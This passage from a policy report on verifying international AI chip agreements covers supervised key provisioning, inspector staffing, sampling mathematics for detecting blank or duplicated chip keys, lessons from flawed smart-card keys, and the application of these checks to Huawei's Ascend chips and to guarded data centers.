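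The two sides also need to agree in advance on what to do if they disagree about the equipment. Under the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range, US inspectors monitored a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk. The plant also made a permitted missile, and a large American X-ray machine called CargoScan was supposed to scan departing railcars. Lifflander (2015) recounts that in March 1990 a missile left the plant while the two sides disagreed about whether the machine was ready. They settled the dispute within the month, after changes to the equipment and procedures met Soviet concerns.

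For AI chips, the safer default is to let nothing leave until the inspectors have checked it. American slaughterhouses are a domestic precedent. Scher and colleagues point out that they can't operate unless federal inspection staff are on site. But under this default, the inspecting side could halt production by staying away or claiming its equipment is broken. As with activation, the agreement would need a deadline, after which a neutral team could take over the check.

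### The measures proposed by Aarne and Petrie

Aarne and Petrie give one of the more detailed published lists of production oversight measures. They wrote it for their proposed guarantee processor and the devices that contain it, and they discuss supervision by an international body, individual states or both. The list doesn't cover key installation, though most of the measures would affect it.

| Measure | How it would work | Bearing on keys |
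|---|---|---|
| Control of fabrication equipment | Machines make another design only with an international representative's approval | Protects the circuit that creates and uses the key |
| Independent testing | Someone other than the manufacturer tests every guarantee processor | Would find blank chips if the tests included a challenge |
| Random assignment to test sites | The producer can't choose where a chip goes | Makes it harder to send chips to a corrupt provisioning station |
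| Cameras, access controls and background checks | They cover every facility in the production process | Deters swaps and theft, but can't show whether someone copied a key |
| Resident staff | For example, one person from each major bloc is present at any time | Provides witnesses for counts, seals and provisioning |
| Sealed transport | Tamper-evident packaging protects parts between sites | Makes it harder to remove blank dies or substitute others |
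| Testing and imaging of samples | About one finished device in 1,000 gets extensive tests, with detailed imaging for some or all of those | Could reveal a rigged random number generator or a hidden way around the key |

If inspectors sampled one device in 1,000, they would take an average of one package from every two and a half lots like the one above. If 1,000 devices had been altered, the sample would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one of them. (Aarne and Petrie give this figure correctly, but their footnote labels the formula as the chance of including none.) Sampled packages need their own line in the reconciliation, and their certificates need to be revoked after imaging destroys the packages.

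Aarne and Petrie argue that the layers would be largely independent. An attacker would have to compromise manufacturing equipment, control where the altered chips went for testing and then avoid the final sample. They expect even an imperfect version to make production harder to attack than other parts of the system.

That argument is more convincing for altered circuits, which imaging may find, than for copied keys, which leave almost no trace in the finished chip.

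Aarne and Petrie suggest testing the oversight process itself, which may be their most useful suggestion for key provisioning. Authorised teams, including intelligence agencies, would try to compromise production and earn rewards if they succeeded. In a provisioning plant, one team could try to get a certificate for a laptop, while another tried to remove a working die without causing a gap. They also want the oversight procedures to be public. They reason that the likely attackers are the participating states, which would know the procedures anyway, so secrecy would mainly keep independent critics from examining them.

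### Resident inspectors, cameras and visits

Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people. The 168 hours in a week would occupy 4.2 people working 40 hours each, and cover for leave, illness and training raises that to about five. A test plant might need one post at the provisioning station and another for counts, destruction and sealing, or ten people in all. If the second post is needed only during weekday shifts, two people could fill it, for a total of seven.

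The number of sites matters more. Five test firms with two full posts each would need 50 inspectors, not counting anyone at the foundry or any interpreters and technicians. If two blocs each insisted on their own staff, the total would double. If each bloc instead had one person on duty at a time, as Aarne and Petrie suggest, it would need five people per site, but that person couldn't watch provisioning and destruction at the same time, so the plant would have to schedule them separately.

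Teams of this size have precedents. According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the United States could station up to 30 resident inspectors at a Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk, and the Soviet Union could station as many at an American one in Magna, Utah. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency describes the monitoring as continuous, and 30 people could fill about six posts around the clock. American nuclear power plants have two resident inspectors each, according to Scher and colleagues, which is too few to fill even one post around the clock.

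The missile inspectors could concentrate on vehicles large enough to carry a relevant missile, and weigh or sometimes X-ray them. Chips are harder to find because twenty bare accelerator dies would fit in a coat pocket. Inspectors at the gate of a chip plant would have to search people as well as vehicles, so they need to be on the production floor instead.

Remote monitoring needs fewer people. The IAEA has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and over 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities, according to figures cited by Scher and colleagues. One post in a monitoring centre, staffed around the clock, might cover several chip plants, with technicians travelling to repair equipment. Nobody would have to watch all the video. The GSMA, for example, has factories record the time of each two-person check so that an auditor can find the matching footage.

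But a remote team can't quickly inspect a suspicious cable or stop someone from carrying a tray away, so part of the response would have to be automatic. For example, the inspectors' HSM could stop signing whenever a camera went dark or a seal stopped transmitting. The producer would also worry that the video might reveal its methods, so both sides would need to agree on the camera angles, the resolution and perhaps a delay before the footage left the plant.

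Unannounced visits are the cheapest option. In 2024, the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 field verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, an average of a little over two per location. If three inspectors visited a chip plant 12 times a year and each spent a week per visit, including travel, the visits would take 36 weeks of work a year, less than one full-time job.

Inspectors could miss diversions that happen between visits. If a plant works 300 days a year, diverts dies on ten of them and receives inspectors on 12 random days, the chance that a visit falls on one of the ten is only about one in three. Travel also gives the producer some warning. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach sites with large groups of AI chips within 12 hours from an international airport, but a producer could hide a tray of dies in much less time.

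Workers may notice things that cameras and visitors miss. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says interviews and whistleblower programmes are likely to be effective for verifying many kinds of claims, including those about chip production. A test engineer would know if the plant ran an unrecorded shift. But in a rival state, that engineer might face serious punishment for reporting it, so inspectors couldn't treat silence as evidence that nothing had happened.

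Signed logs and unannounced visits will often be enough for a designer auditing its contractor. Inspecting a rival's plant requires resident inspectors at the provisioning station, the destruction machine and the packing table, with cameras and seals covering the dies between those points. If there aren't enough inspectors for every plant, an agreement could restrict AI chip testing to the plants they can staff.

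## Checking finished chips for missing and duplicated keys

Even a well-staffed inspection can miss a chip, so inspectors need ways to find errors and cheating after a run has ended. The easiest is to search the list of certified public keys for repeats. Challenging chips in data centers takes more work but can also find chips missing from the list. Nobody appears to have published such a procedure for AI chips, so the sampling plans and the field check below are worked examples.

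### Searching the list for repeats

Each certificate adds a public key and a device identifier to the registry. A computer can sort the registry by public key, which puts identical keys next to each other. A million keys of the size NVIDIA uses take up about 100 megabytes, and sorting them takes about 20 million comparisons, compared with 500 billion to check every pair. The chance that any two of a million honest chips have generated the same key is less than one in 10¹⁰⁰, so any repeat almost certainly has a cause other than chance.

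| What the list shows | Harmless explanation | Possible fault |
|---|---|---|
| One key and one identifier on two certificates | The issuer renewed the certificate | The issuer failed to cancel the old one |
| One key with two identifiers | None, unless someone mistyped an identifier | Duplicated key |
| One identifier with two keys | The design gives each chip two types of key, as Caliptra does | A second chip with a copied identifier, or a key on a laptop |
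| An identifier from wafer probe with no key | The die failed a later test | Blank chip |

Certificate renewals can produce many harmless duplicate keys. In *Factoring RSA Keys from Certified Smart Cards*, Bernstein, Chang and colleagues (2013) studied more than two million keys from Taiwanese identity cards and found 171,366 that appeared more than once. All the repeats seemed to come from renewed certificates that reused the holder's old key. Inspectors should therefore compare the identifiers attached to matching keys before they raise an alarm.

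A real duplicate key can be a sign of a much larger problem. Postimees reports that a search in Estonia began with two matching public keys and uncovered over 74,000 affected cards. If two AI chips have the same key, inspectors should suspect every chip from the station that provisioned them until they know the cause.

Both sides need to know that they are sorting the same list. Cankaya proposes using a Merkle tree to fingerprint TSMC's list of chip identifiers, and the same method would suit public keys. A computer hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash remains. This top hash is the fingerprint, and the list's owner publishes a new one with each batch. For a list of a million keys, 20 hashes are enough to prove that a particular key is on it, without revealing the others.

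Sorting can't find a twin (a second chip with the same device key) that never passed through the provisioning station. If the producer writes chip 4's device secret into another chip away from the station, the registry still has only one entry for public key 13. A blank chip that skipped both the probe record and the station has no entry. Inspectors have to examine chips to find either kind.

### Sampling for chips without keys

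A blank chip can't answer a challenge, so inspectors will notice it if they pick it and nothing else answers in its place. If they pick each chip with probability p, any one bad chip escapes with probability 1 − p. Two bad chips both escape with probability (1 − p)², and n bad chips all escape with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For 1,000 bad chips and the one-in-1,000 sample that Aarne and Petrie suggest, this gives the 63 percent mentioned earlier, because 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.37. Raising the 63 percent to 95 percent requires a chance of escape of 0.05. The thousandth root of 0.05 is about 0.997, so p must be about 0.3 percent.

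| Bad chips | Sampling rate for a 95 percent chance | Challenges in a stock of one million |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.03 percent | 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 percent | 3,000 |
| 100 | 3 percent | 30,000 |
| 10 | 26 percent | 259,000 |
| 1 | 95 percent | 950,000 |

The required sampling rate depends on the number of bad chips and hardly at all on the total number of chips. Sampling therefore works well for enforcing limits on large training runs but offers almost no protection against model theft, where one bad chip could be enough.

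The formula assumes that the test always detects a bad chip. If it detects only half of the bad chips tested, p becomes p/2. With 1,000 bad chips and a testing rate of 0.3 percent, the chance of detection then drops from 95 to 78 percent. A simple challenge should rarely miss a blank chip, but imaging could easily miss a small change to a circuit.

Inspectors also need to sample from both the registry and the data center's racks. If they pick identifiers from the registry and ask to see those chips, they can find certificates that have no matching chip, but they will never pick an unregistered chip. If they pick positions in the racks, they can find blank chips, but not certificates for keys held on a laptop. The two sides should choose the random numbers jointly, so that neither can influence what gets sampled.

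### Why duplicated keys are harder to find

A twin passes a challenge because its key is valid. Inspectors who have only the keys they collected will notice a duplicate only if they draw both chips. If they sample each chip independently at rate f, they draw both members of a given pair with probability f². With c pairs, the chance of drawing at least one complete pair is:

1 − (1 − f²)ᶜ

At a sampling rate of 1 percent, the chance of picking both chips in a given pair that shares a key (f²) is one in 10,000. With 1,000 such pairs, the chance of detecting any duplication is only about 9.5 percent. The sample would contain about 20 of the 2,000 chips with duplicated keys on average, almost always without their partners. If those 2,000 chips had no keys instead, the same sample would almost certainly include at least one.

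For a 95 percent chance with 1,000 pairs, f² has to be about 0.3 percent, so f has to be about 5.5 percent. In a stock of a million chips, that means 55,000 challenges instead of 3,000. At 30 seconds each, they would take about 460 hours instead of 25.

A duplicated key is much easier to find when more chips share it. If 1,000 chips have the same key, a 1 percent sample will include ten of them on average, and the chance of drawing at least two is 99.95 percent. In the table, 2,000 chips are divided into groups of different sizes, and 1 percent of the chips are sampled.

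| How the chips share keys | Chance of seeing any key twice |
|---|---|
| 1,000 pairs | 9.5 percent |
| 200 groups of 10 | 58 percent |
| 20 groups of 100 | 99.8 percent |
| 2 groups of 1,000 | Over 99.99 percent |

A faulty machine might write one key into hundreds of chips, and a small sample would probably expose it. A deliberate cheat who understood the formula for the chance of detection would put each duplicated key in only two chips, which a small sample would probably miss.

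Good location records remove most of this advantage. Aarne and Petrie want a registry to record who owns each chip and ideally where it is. If the registry lists public key 13 in one building and inspectors find it in another, that single chip gives them a reason to investigate. With 1,000 hidden twins among the chips available for inspection, a 1 percent sample would almost certainly include at least one. If the twins are in the same building as their partners, inspectors who count the accelerators should find more than the registry lists.

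Without location records, the way inspectors spread their visits affects their chance of finding duplicated keys. Suppose 1,000 registered chips are in one of 20 equally sized data centers and all their twins are in another. A team that visits two sites at random and challenges every chip there covers 10 percent of the stock but has only a 1 in 190 chance of picking the two sites that hold the pairs. Sampling 10 percent of the chips independently across all 20 sites would find at least one pair more than 99.9 percent of the time.

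All these figures hold only if every chip is available for inspectors to sample. If the twins are in a secret data center, the chance of drawing a pair is zero at any sampling rate. Aarne and Petrie would use random data center inspections and intelligence agencies to look for such sites, but they acknowledge that proving no secret government data center exists would be quite difficult. They also propose giving each customer a random selection of devices. This would help against a producer who wanted to send altered chips to one buyer, but not against a state that makes chips for itself.

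### Challenging two suspected twins

If inspectors see public key 13 at one site on Monday and at another on Thursday, the producer may say that someone moved the chip. To rule this out, inspectors can challenge both chips at the same time:

1. An inspector at each site seals the suspected package in place, so that nobody can swap it.
2. Both inspectors disconnect the packages from the producer's network, connect them to power and wiring that the inspectors control, and enclose them in shielding that blocks radio signals.
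3. At an agreed time, each inspector sends a different fresh nonce.
4. Each package signs its nonce, and the inspectors check both signatures against public key 13.
5. The packages stay under seal until both sides have examined the records.

If the isolation worked and both packages give valid answers, both contain the key. If only one answers, the other may be broken, or it may have relayed its earlier challenges to the one that answered. A producer could also have programmed one package to stay silent, so an agreement should let inspectors keep a silent package for further tests.

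The isolation in step 2 is necessary because a package without a key can forward its nonce to a chip or laptop that has one. Timing the answer won't expose a nearby relay, because light travels 30 metres and back in only 0.2 microseconds, and ordinary variation in the chip's signing time would probably hide that delay. The producer should want the isolation too, since without it a dishonest inspector could relay a challenge to a genuine chip and then claim to have found a twin.

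Reading a chip's stored details can't replace this procedure. Estonians have used their identity cards to collect loyalty rewards, print documents and open doors. Morgan and Parsovs (2017), in *Using the Estonian Electronic Identity Card for Authentication to a Machine*, built a device that imitates the card and concluded that these uses gave the terminals little or no assurance about who was holding the card.

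### Weak keys on certified Taiwanese cards

A list with no repeats can still contain keys that outsiders can work out. In 2003, Taiwan's government introduced cards that let citizens file taxes and use other services online. Each card generated its own RSA keys, and an official placed the card in a machine that obtained the certificates. The cards had FIPS 140-2 Level 2 certification, and their chip had a Common Criteria certificate.

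Bernstein and colleagues downloaded the public certificates in March 2012 and looked for RSA keys that shared one of their two secret primes. For example, two public keys might contain the products 1,591 and 1,517, whose prime factors are hard to see at a glance. Subtracting one from the other gives 74, and dividing 1,517 by 74 leaves a remainder of 37, which divides both products exactly. The products are therefore 37 × 43 and 37 × 41, and both keys are broken. Checking two million keys in pairs would take about two trillion such calculations, but a faster method processed the whole collection in 45 minutes on four processor cores.

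This test broke 103 keys. One prime appeared in 46 of them, and in binary it was two ones followed almost entirely by zeros. Other primes repeated a short pattern, such as 001, throughout. The researchers worked out how the faulty generator produced these patterns, then tried other primes it might have made, which raised the total to 125. A more advanced method found primes that were close to a pattern but had errors in some bits. The final total was 184 broken keys, of which 81 shared no prime with any other key.

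The chip's random number generator sometimes failed. The chip had built-in tests that should have caught such extreme failures, but the certificate authority had issued some cards, about 10,000 by its own estimate, with the tests switched off. The card's FIPS certification didn't prevent this because it covered only one of the card's operating modes.

At first, the authorities cancelled only the certificates with shared primes and replaced the affected cards. After receiving the longer list in 2013, they began tracing the whole batch through 408 registration offices. Bernstein and colleagues argue that the authorities should have cancelled every key from that generation of hardware as soon as they learned of a repeated prime. They also warn that finding no shared primes doesn't show that the keys are secure. If the cards had put their serial numbers into the primes, no two primes would have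 matched, but an attacker could still have predicted them.

The same warning applies to an AI chip that computes its secret from its identifier. The project's FAQ page, also called *Factoring RSA keys from certified smart cards* (2013), recommends that the manufacturer disclose the generator's full design and give researchers copies of the hardware. Inspectors could ask a chipmaker for both, since testing the generator directly reveals more than testing the keys it produces.

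### Which tests work on elliptic-curve keys

AI chips mostly use elliptic-curve keys, which have no secret prime factors that two keys could share, as RSA keys do. The flaw in Infineon's library also has no direct equivalent in elliptic-curve keys. According to Cybernetica, elliptic-curve keys on the affected Estonian chip were safe from that flaw, and Estonia switched the cards to them.

| Test | Use on elliptic-curve keys |
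|---|---|
| Search for identical public keys | Works unchanged |
| Search for shared primes | Doesn't apply |
| Search for Infineon's pattern | Doesn't apply |
| Try predictable secrets | Works if inspectors guess private keys instead of primes |
| Check that the public key is valid | Works, with a different calculation |
| Compare signatures for repeated random numbers | Works if inspectors collect enough signatures |

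Inspectors test for predictable secrets by guessing private keys, calculating the matching public keys and looking them up in the registry. They could try small numbers, repeated bit patterns and simple functions of each chip's identifier. If they can guess all but 60 bits of a private key, standard methods can find the rest in roughly a billion steps. But if the producer derived each private key by mixing the identifier with a long master number, inspectors who don't know that number would find nothing.

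Predictable keys can be large. Jacobson (2020) describes weak private keys that can be spread across the whole range from 1 to p. They arise from the factors of p − 1, and choosing p suitably avoids them. In the toy system, where p is 11, repeatedly multiplying by 3 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 11 gives only the private keys 3, 9, 5, 4 and 1. A generator restricted to a similar set at real key sizes would produce keys that looked unrelated, but an attacker who knew the set would have far fewer keys to search.

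A validity check catches damaged public keys, such as the corrupted ones in some Estonian certificates. An elliptic-curve public key is a pair of numbers that must satisfy the curve's equation. For example, suppose the equation is y² = x³ + 7 and the two sides must leave the same remainder when divided by 23. The pair (1, 10) is valid because both sides leave 8. If an error changes it to (1, 11), the key is invalid because the left side leaves 6 and the right side leaves 8. The security firm NCC Group writes in *An illustrated guide to elliptic curve cryptography validation* that several standards require such checks but software often omits them.

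Signatures can also reveal that a chip has reused a random number. In the toy scheme, the chip with private key 7 answered nonce 9 with (16, 3). If it used the same random number for nonce 10, it would answer (16, 10), and the repeated 16 would show the reuse. Dividing the difference between the second parts of the answers (10 − 3 = 7) by the difference between the two mixes (4 − 3 = 1) then gives the private key, 7. Inspectors should look for such repeats among the answers they collect, though they would then learn the key, which the producer may not like.

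Google built similar tests to examine keys from equipment it couldn't see inside, including proprietary HSMs. Barbosa and Bleichenbacher (2022), in *Announcing the Open Sourcing of Paranoid's Library*, report that one of the tests can usually detect a particular poor random number generator from two signatures on a 256-bit curve. They hadn't had significant success with the same test on a 384-bit curve, the size of NVIDIA's H100 identity key.

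Google ran the tests on public logs containing more than 7 billion website certificates. According to Google's *paranoid crypto* page, the tests found no weak elliptic-curve keys or signatures, but thousands of weak RSA keys, including 2,875 with the Infineon flaw and 1,860 with shared primes. This is some evidence that elliptic-curve keys are less prone to accidental weakness. However, there are fewer ways to test them, and Google warns that unknown flaws are much harder to detect than known ones. Tests designed to find accidental flaws are also unlikely to catch a state that has carefully rigged its generator.

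### Why inspectors can't detect a copied key

A copied key leaves almost no trace in the finished chip, and challenging the chip can't reveal the copy either. The verifier has only the nonce, the answer and the public key, and a laptop with a copy of the private key can answer as well as the chip can. Sending more challenges or sampling more chips doesn't help, because a correct answer shows only that the responder has the key, not whether anyone else does.

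An RSA public key can give a clue about what created it. In *The Million-Key Question*, Švenda, Nemec and colleagues analysed over 60 million key pairs to see whether public keys reveal how a device or program chose its primes. Cybernetica ran statistical tests of this kind on the Estonian keys. An elliptic-curve key gives no such clue if the private key is properly random, because the public key then looks random whichever machine created it. If Estonia's cards had used elliptic-curve keys, investigators might have found only the exact duplicates. The RSA tests could show that a machine outside the card had created a key, but not whether anyone had kept a copy.

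Careless use of a copied key may reveal that the copy exists. For example, if each chip added a rising count to its signed reports and the registry received two different reports with count 42 from the same key, a copy might be in use. But a producer could keep the counts consistent, or switch off the chip whenever the copy was answering. Checking reports also can't detect a copy that nobody has used yet.

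Attackers can also steal keys after chips leave the factory. *Breaking the Estonian ID card revisited* (Svenda, 2025) lists, among other security chip failures, a 2019 attack on Intel and ST security modules that leaked information through the time they took to create elliptic-curve signatures. Even a perfect provisioning record wouldn't reveal such a theft, so inspectors would also have to review how the chip protects its key in use.

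A University of Tartu article by Harrik reports that security audits in Estonia missed for five years that keys were being generated outside the cards. Margus Arm of the Information System Authority replied that audits check whether a process meets its requirements and can't find faults in the requirements. That reply doesn't fit this case well, because the contract required the cards to generate their own keys. Parsovs wanted a technical solution that would stay secure even if the manufacturer was malicious. He suggested threshold cryptography, the kind of key splitting that the Myst prototype uses, but said it would need significant further research and development.

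For AI chips, the split key described earlier would be one such solution, and joint key generation would be a weaker one. Either one has to be in place when the chip creates its key, because inspectors who arrive later can't tell whether the key has been copied.

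## Applying the procedure to AI chips made in China

The hardest case is most likely to arise in China, because its leading accelerators come from companies that all answer to one government. Inspectors there would first need a list of factories, and public sources provide only a partial one.

### Who makes the chips

Huawei's Ascend processors are the main Chinese alternative to NVIDIA's. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026), the foundry SMIC makes the current model, the Ascend 950PR, on a process called N+3. Huawei reportedly aims to produce about 750,000 in 2026 and is adding two fabrication plants of its own.

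The best physical evidence is a teardown of a Huawei phone processor that SMIC built on N+3, reported in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026). The teardown confirms that N+3 is in commercial use, but not that the Ascend 950PR uses it.

| What inspectors would need to know | Best public answer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry for the Ascend 950PR | SMIC, on N+3 | Reported |
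| Whether N+3 is in commercial use | Yes, in the Kirin 9030 phone processor | Confirmed by teardown |
| Output in 2026 | About 750,000 of the 950PR | Reported target, not a count |
| Huawei's own fabrication plants | Two on the way | Reported, with unclear ownership |
| Next design | Ascend 960DT, in early 2027 | Announced by Huawei |
| Firms and sites for wafer probe, packaging and final test | None confirmed | Unknown |

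The last row matters most for provisioning. China has large assembly and test firms, such as JCET and Tongfu Microelectronics, but we can't tell from their size which of them, if any, handles Ascend chips. There also seems to be no public site-by-site account for smaller designers such as MetaX. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, mentions MetaX's C600 processor.

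### How many sites and inspectors

The number of chips wouldn't be a problem. If plants work 300 days a year, 750,000 chips come to 2,500 a day. At 30 seconds for each final challenge, one socket could handle a day's chips in about 21 hours.

The number of sites could make the procedure hard to staff. In the simplest case, SMIC makes and probes every Ascend wafer at one plant, and one contractor packages and tests the chips at another, so inspectors have two sites to cover. If SMIC and the two Huawei plants each probe their own wafers, and two contractors each package at one site and test at another, there are seven sites. Staffing two posts around the clock takes ten people per site, so the inspecting side would need 70 people. Every other Chinese designer with its own test contractor would add at least one more site.

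Two and seven are guesses about an unpublished supply chain, so an agreement would have to start with a declaration of sites. Inspectors could compare that declaration with shipping records, satellite images and interviews. They could also use device identifiers to trace chips in a data center back to a plant.

### Accelerators hidden among phone chips

If SMIC makes the Ascend 950PR on N+3, accelerators and phone processors could come from the same production line. An undeclared lot of accelerators could then pass as a lot of phone chips.

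Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC wants to make 100,000 wafers a month on its 7- and 5-nanometre processes, and that it gets far fewer good dies per wafer than TSMC does. SMIC's actual yield isn't public. Suppose a wafer holds 60 accelerator dies and 30 percent of them end up in working accelerators with one compute die each. Each wafer then gives 18 accelerators, and the target of 750,000 a year takes about 3,500 wafers a month. Diverting 1 percent of the planned capacity, or 1,000 wafers a month, would produce 216,000 undeclared accelerators a year.

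Inspectors who follow only the declared lots would miss every accelerator made in an undeclared lot. They would do better to photograph every wafer that leaves the plant, at a resolution too low to show circuits. Phone processors are much smaller than accelerators, so a wafer holds several hundred of them but only about sixty accelerators, and even a low-resolution photograph would clearly show the difference. A producer could avoid detection by building accelerators from several small dies, but it would have to design them that way from the start.

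Photographs at the gate don't cover dies that a producer might have bought abroad or made before the agreement. These dies would never pass through a supervised probe floor, so the inspecting side would have to ask for a declaration of existing stocks and treat any unkeyed die found later as a violation.

Chinese production also weakens a common argument that chip tracking is feasible. Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking to work because a few firms dominate the supply chain. TSMC does most of the advanced packaging, ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, and three companies make high-bandwidth memory. In the worst case, they argue, those firms could halt production. But SMIC's N+3 process doesn't use ASML's most advanced machines, and a chip that China packages domestically doesn't need TSMC. Halting such production would require either China's cooperation or cutting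 off other supplies.

### Keys and secure boot in Ascend chips

The main public work on Ascend's security comes from Huawei researchers. *Ascend-CC* (Dhar et al., 2024) describes a way to protect an AI model from the server that the accelerator is plugged into. The model's owner sends it encrypted, and only the accelerator decrypts it. While a task runs, the server loses access to the task's memory. The accelerator also attests to the task, so the owner can check that the intended model ran. The researchers found little loss of speed in tests with Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models.

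NVIDIA's version also needs a protected environment on the server's CPU, whereas *Ascend-CC* requires no trust in the server. But someone still has to create and certify the key behind the attestation, so the owner has to trust Huawei instead of the cloud company. This doesn't help inspectors who regard Huawei as part of the adversary.

A research design is also weak evidence about products. No newer source appears to establish whether the 950PR has a per-chip key, who certifies it, or at which production step it enters the chip. Secure boot, which makes a chip reject firmware without the designer's signature, is common in data-center hardware, so Ascend chips may well have it. But secure boot can work with one public key shared by every chip of a model, so it wouldn't show that each chip has its own identity.

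What Huawei has already built would determine how soon supervised provisioning could start:

- If Ascend chips already create their own keys, inspectors could add a second certificate at final test without any change to the silicon.
- If the factory injects the keys, inspectors would have to supervise the HSM, or Huawei would have to change the method.
- If the chips have no keys, Huawei would have to redesign them. A separate security chip on the circuit board would be quicker, but someone could move it to another accelerator.

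Ma reports that Huawei plans annual upgrades through 2029 and has brought the 960DT forward by three quarters. Frequent new designs give Huawei regular chances to add the necessary circuits. But inspectors would have to review a new layout every year, and they would fall behind if each review took longer than a year.

### What China would fear

China has already questioned an American company about possible foreign controls in its chips. In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20 and hand over supporting material. NVIDIA had designed the H20, an accelerator, for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips and claims about remote shutdown technology.

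NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors, using the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." (quoted in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which defends an American bill on tracking exported chips). NVIDIA also argued that software features under the user's control aren't hardware backdoors. The Chinese regulator doesn't appear to have published technical evidence of a backdoor, and NVIDIA's denial couldn't prove there wasn't one. An American inspector who asked Huawei about hidden functions in an Ascend chip would be in the same position as the regulator.

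NVIDIA's distinction has since become harder to apply. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the company will require some cloud customers outside the United States to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. Customers who must adopt the software have less control over it than NVIDIA implies.

An activation lock or operating licences could let a foreign government stop Chinese accelerators, so supervised provisioning could require China to accept openly a capability it suspected the H20 of having. A second certificate without a lock would be much easier for China to accept, because the chip would keep running whatever the inspecting side did. If China agreed to anything, it would probably agree to that first.

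Its second fear would be exposing details of its manufacturing. Chipmakers everywhere treat the number of good dies per wafer as a trade secret, but from SMIC's number Washington would also learn how well its export controls work. The machines on the factory floor are just as sensitive. According to Eastland, the Match Act, a bill before Congress, would restrict sales of chipmaking tools to China and require US permission to service restricted tools already there. An American inspector who saw such a tool at SMIC could be a witness in an enforcement case.

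China could reduce this risk by confining inspectors to the test floor and delivering wafers through a sealed hatch. A fixed camera that both sides had examined could take the wafer photographs. An agreement could also ban using inspection data in export control cases, but China would have little way to check whether intelligence agencies complied.

### What the inspecting side would fear

For the inspecting side, undeclared production is the more visible risk. The unclear ownership of Huawei's reported new plants could cause a dispute. China might declare SMIC's and Huawei's plants but leave out one that a local investment fund owns on paper. The agreement should therefore define a site by what it can make, regardless of who owns it.

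Copied keys are harder to deal with, because one government could direct the designer, the foundry and the operator of the signing machine. Joint key generation would give each Ascend chip a new and unique key, but only a split key would stop Huawei from using a copy. Splitting the key would require a chip from the inspecting side in every Ascend package, which is close to what China accused NVIDIA of doing.

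A compromise would be to use the keys only for counting and to assume that Huawei has copies. A location check or a workload report would then prove little. But a registry could still show how many certificates existed, and inspectors in a data center could challenge each package over wiring they controlled.

### Inspecting chips made for American firms

China would be unlikely to admit inspectors to its test plants unless its own inspectors could visit the plants that serve NVIDIA and AMD. TSMC makes the leading American-designed chips, and much of the testing also takes place in Taiwan. Chinese officials would need permission from Taiwan's government to inspect those plants, but Beijing claims the island as its own territory and doesn't recognise that government.

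One solution would be to send packaged chips to a test floor in a third country for provisioning and final test. Chinese inspectors could work there without entering Taiwan, but they wouldn't see wafer probe, so they would have to trust someone else's count of the dies. A neutral team at TSMC could supply that count. China might then ask for neutral teams at SMIC too, and the United States would have to decide whether it trusted them.

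If each side had to show the other its full chip layouts, Huawei would probably learn more from NVIDIA's than NVIDIA would from Huawei's. American firms would therefore resist the design review that the United States most needs in China. Limiting the review to the circuits that create keys and control the processor would protect more secrets, but it could miss a bypass elsewhere on the chip.

Giving each side the same number of challenges could also be unfair. Suppose China has one million accelerators, the United States has 15 million, and each side may challenge 3,000 of the other's. If each country has 1,000 blank chips, American inspectors have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one. Chinese inspectors have only an 18 percent chance, because they sample one chip in 5,000 instead of one in 333. They would need 45,000 challenges to have the same 95 percent chance.

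American firms also sell to customers in many countries, who might not want China to be able to veto their supply. It would help if a chip carried two separate certificates, one from NVIDIA for ordinary customers and one from China for verifying the agreement. If China refused to sign, NVIDIA could still sell the chip, but not to a data center covered by the agreement. Huawei's chips could likewise carry both a Huawei certificate and an American one.

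A clear benefit of reciprocity is that each side has to follow the rules it demands of the other, so neither would be likely to ask for a remote off-switch without a deadline and a neutral party to limit its use. The danger is that both sides, to protect their own secrets, agree on an inspection too weak to find anything.

### Guarding data centers instead of trusting chips

Another approach avoids most of these disputes by assuming that neither side will ever trust the other's chips. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes a version for rival states. It treats every processor as untrustworthy, even after inspection, unless the side relying on it made it domestically. Under that assumption, supervising key provisioning for Ascend chips would not give American inspectors a processor they could rely on.

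The draft puts the checks outside the chip:

1. Guards, cameras and sensors control who and what enters the data center.
2. Devices called network taps copy the traffic to and from the AI servers.
3. Each tap computes a hash of the traffic and sends only the signed hash to the inspecting side. The data center's owner keeps the traffic itself.
4. Later, the inspecting side picks some hashes at random, and the owner has to produce the matching traffic.
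5. Computers in a sealed room check that traffic, for example by running the same work again, and release only an answer the two sides have agreed on in advance, such as whether the model was on an approved list.

The hashes in step 3 stop the owner from changing its claims later, and the sealed room in step 5 protects its secrets. Several computers from different supply chains repeat the calculation, so neither side has to rely on a single machine supplied by the other.

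This system still uses keys, but puts them in the taps. The inspecting side can build the taps and install their keys in its own factory, so the hardest case for key provisioning becomes the easiest. A tap built by the inspecting side might leak the owner's data, so the draft keeps the taps simple and makes them impossible to reprogram.

The draft also relies on deterrence, since a state that wants to cheat secretly has to escape detection every time. This works only if inspectors can tell cheating from error. A failed hash could come from cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray, and a cheat could blame the equipment. The draft therefore calls for testing to identify common false alarms, and for an agreed series of steps that ends in a finding of error or malice. Supervised provisioning needs the same for missing dies and chips that don't respond.

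The two approaches differ in cost, time and coverage. The payroll figure below assumes the 70 inspectors from the earlier example at $300,000 a year each, or $21 million a year in total. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei's AI chip revenue is expected to be about $12 billion in 2026.

| | Supervised provisioning | Guarded sites and network taps |
|---|---|---|
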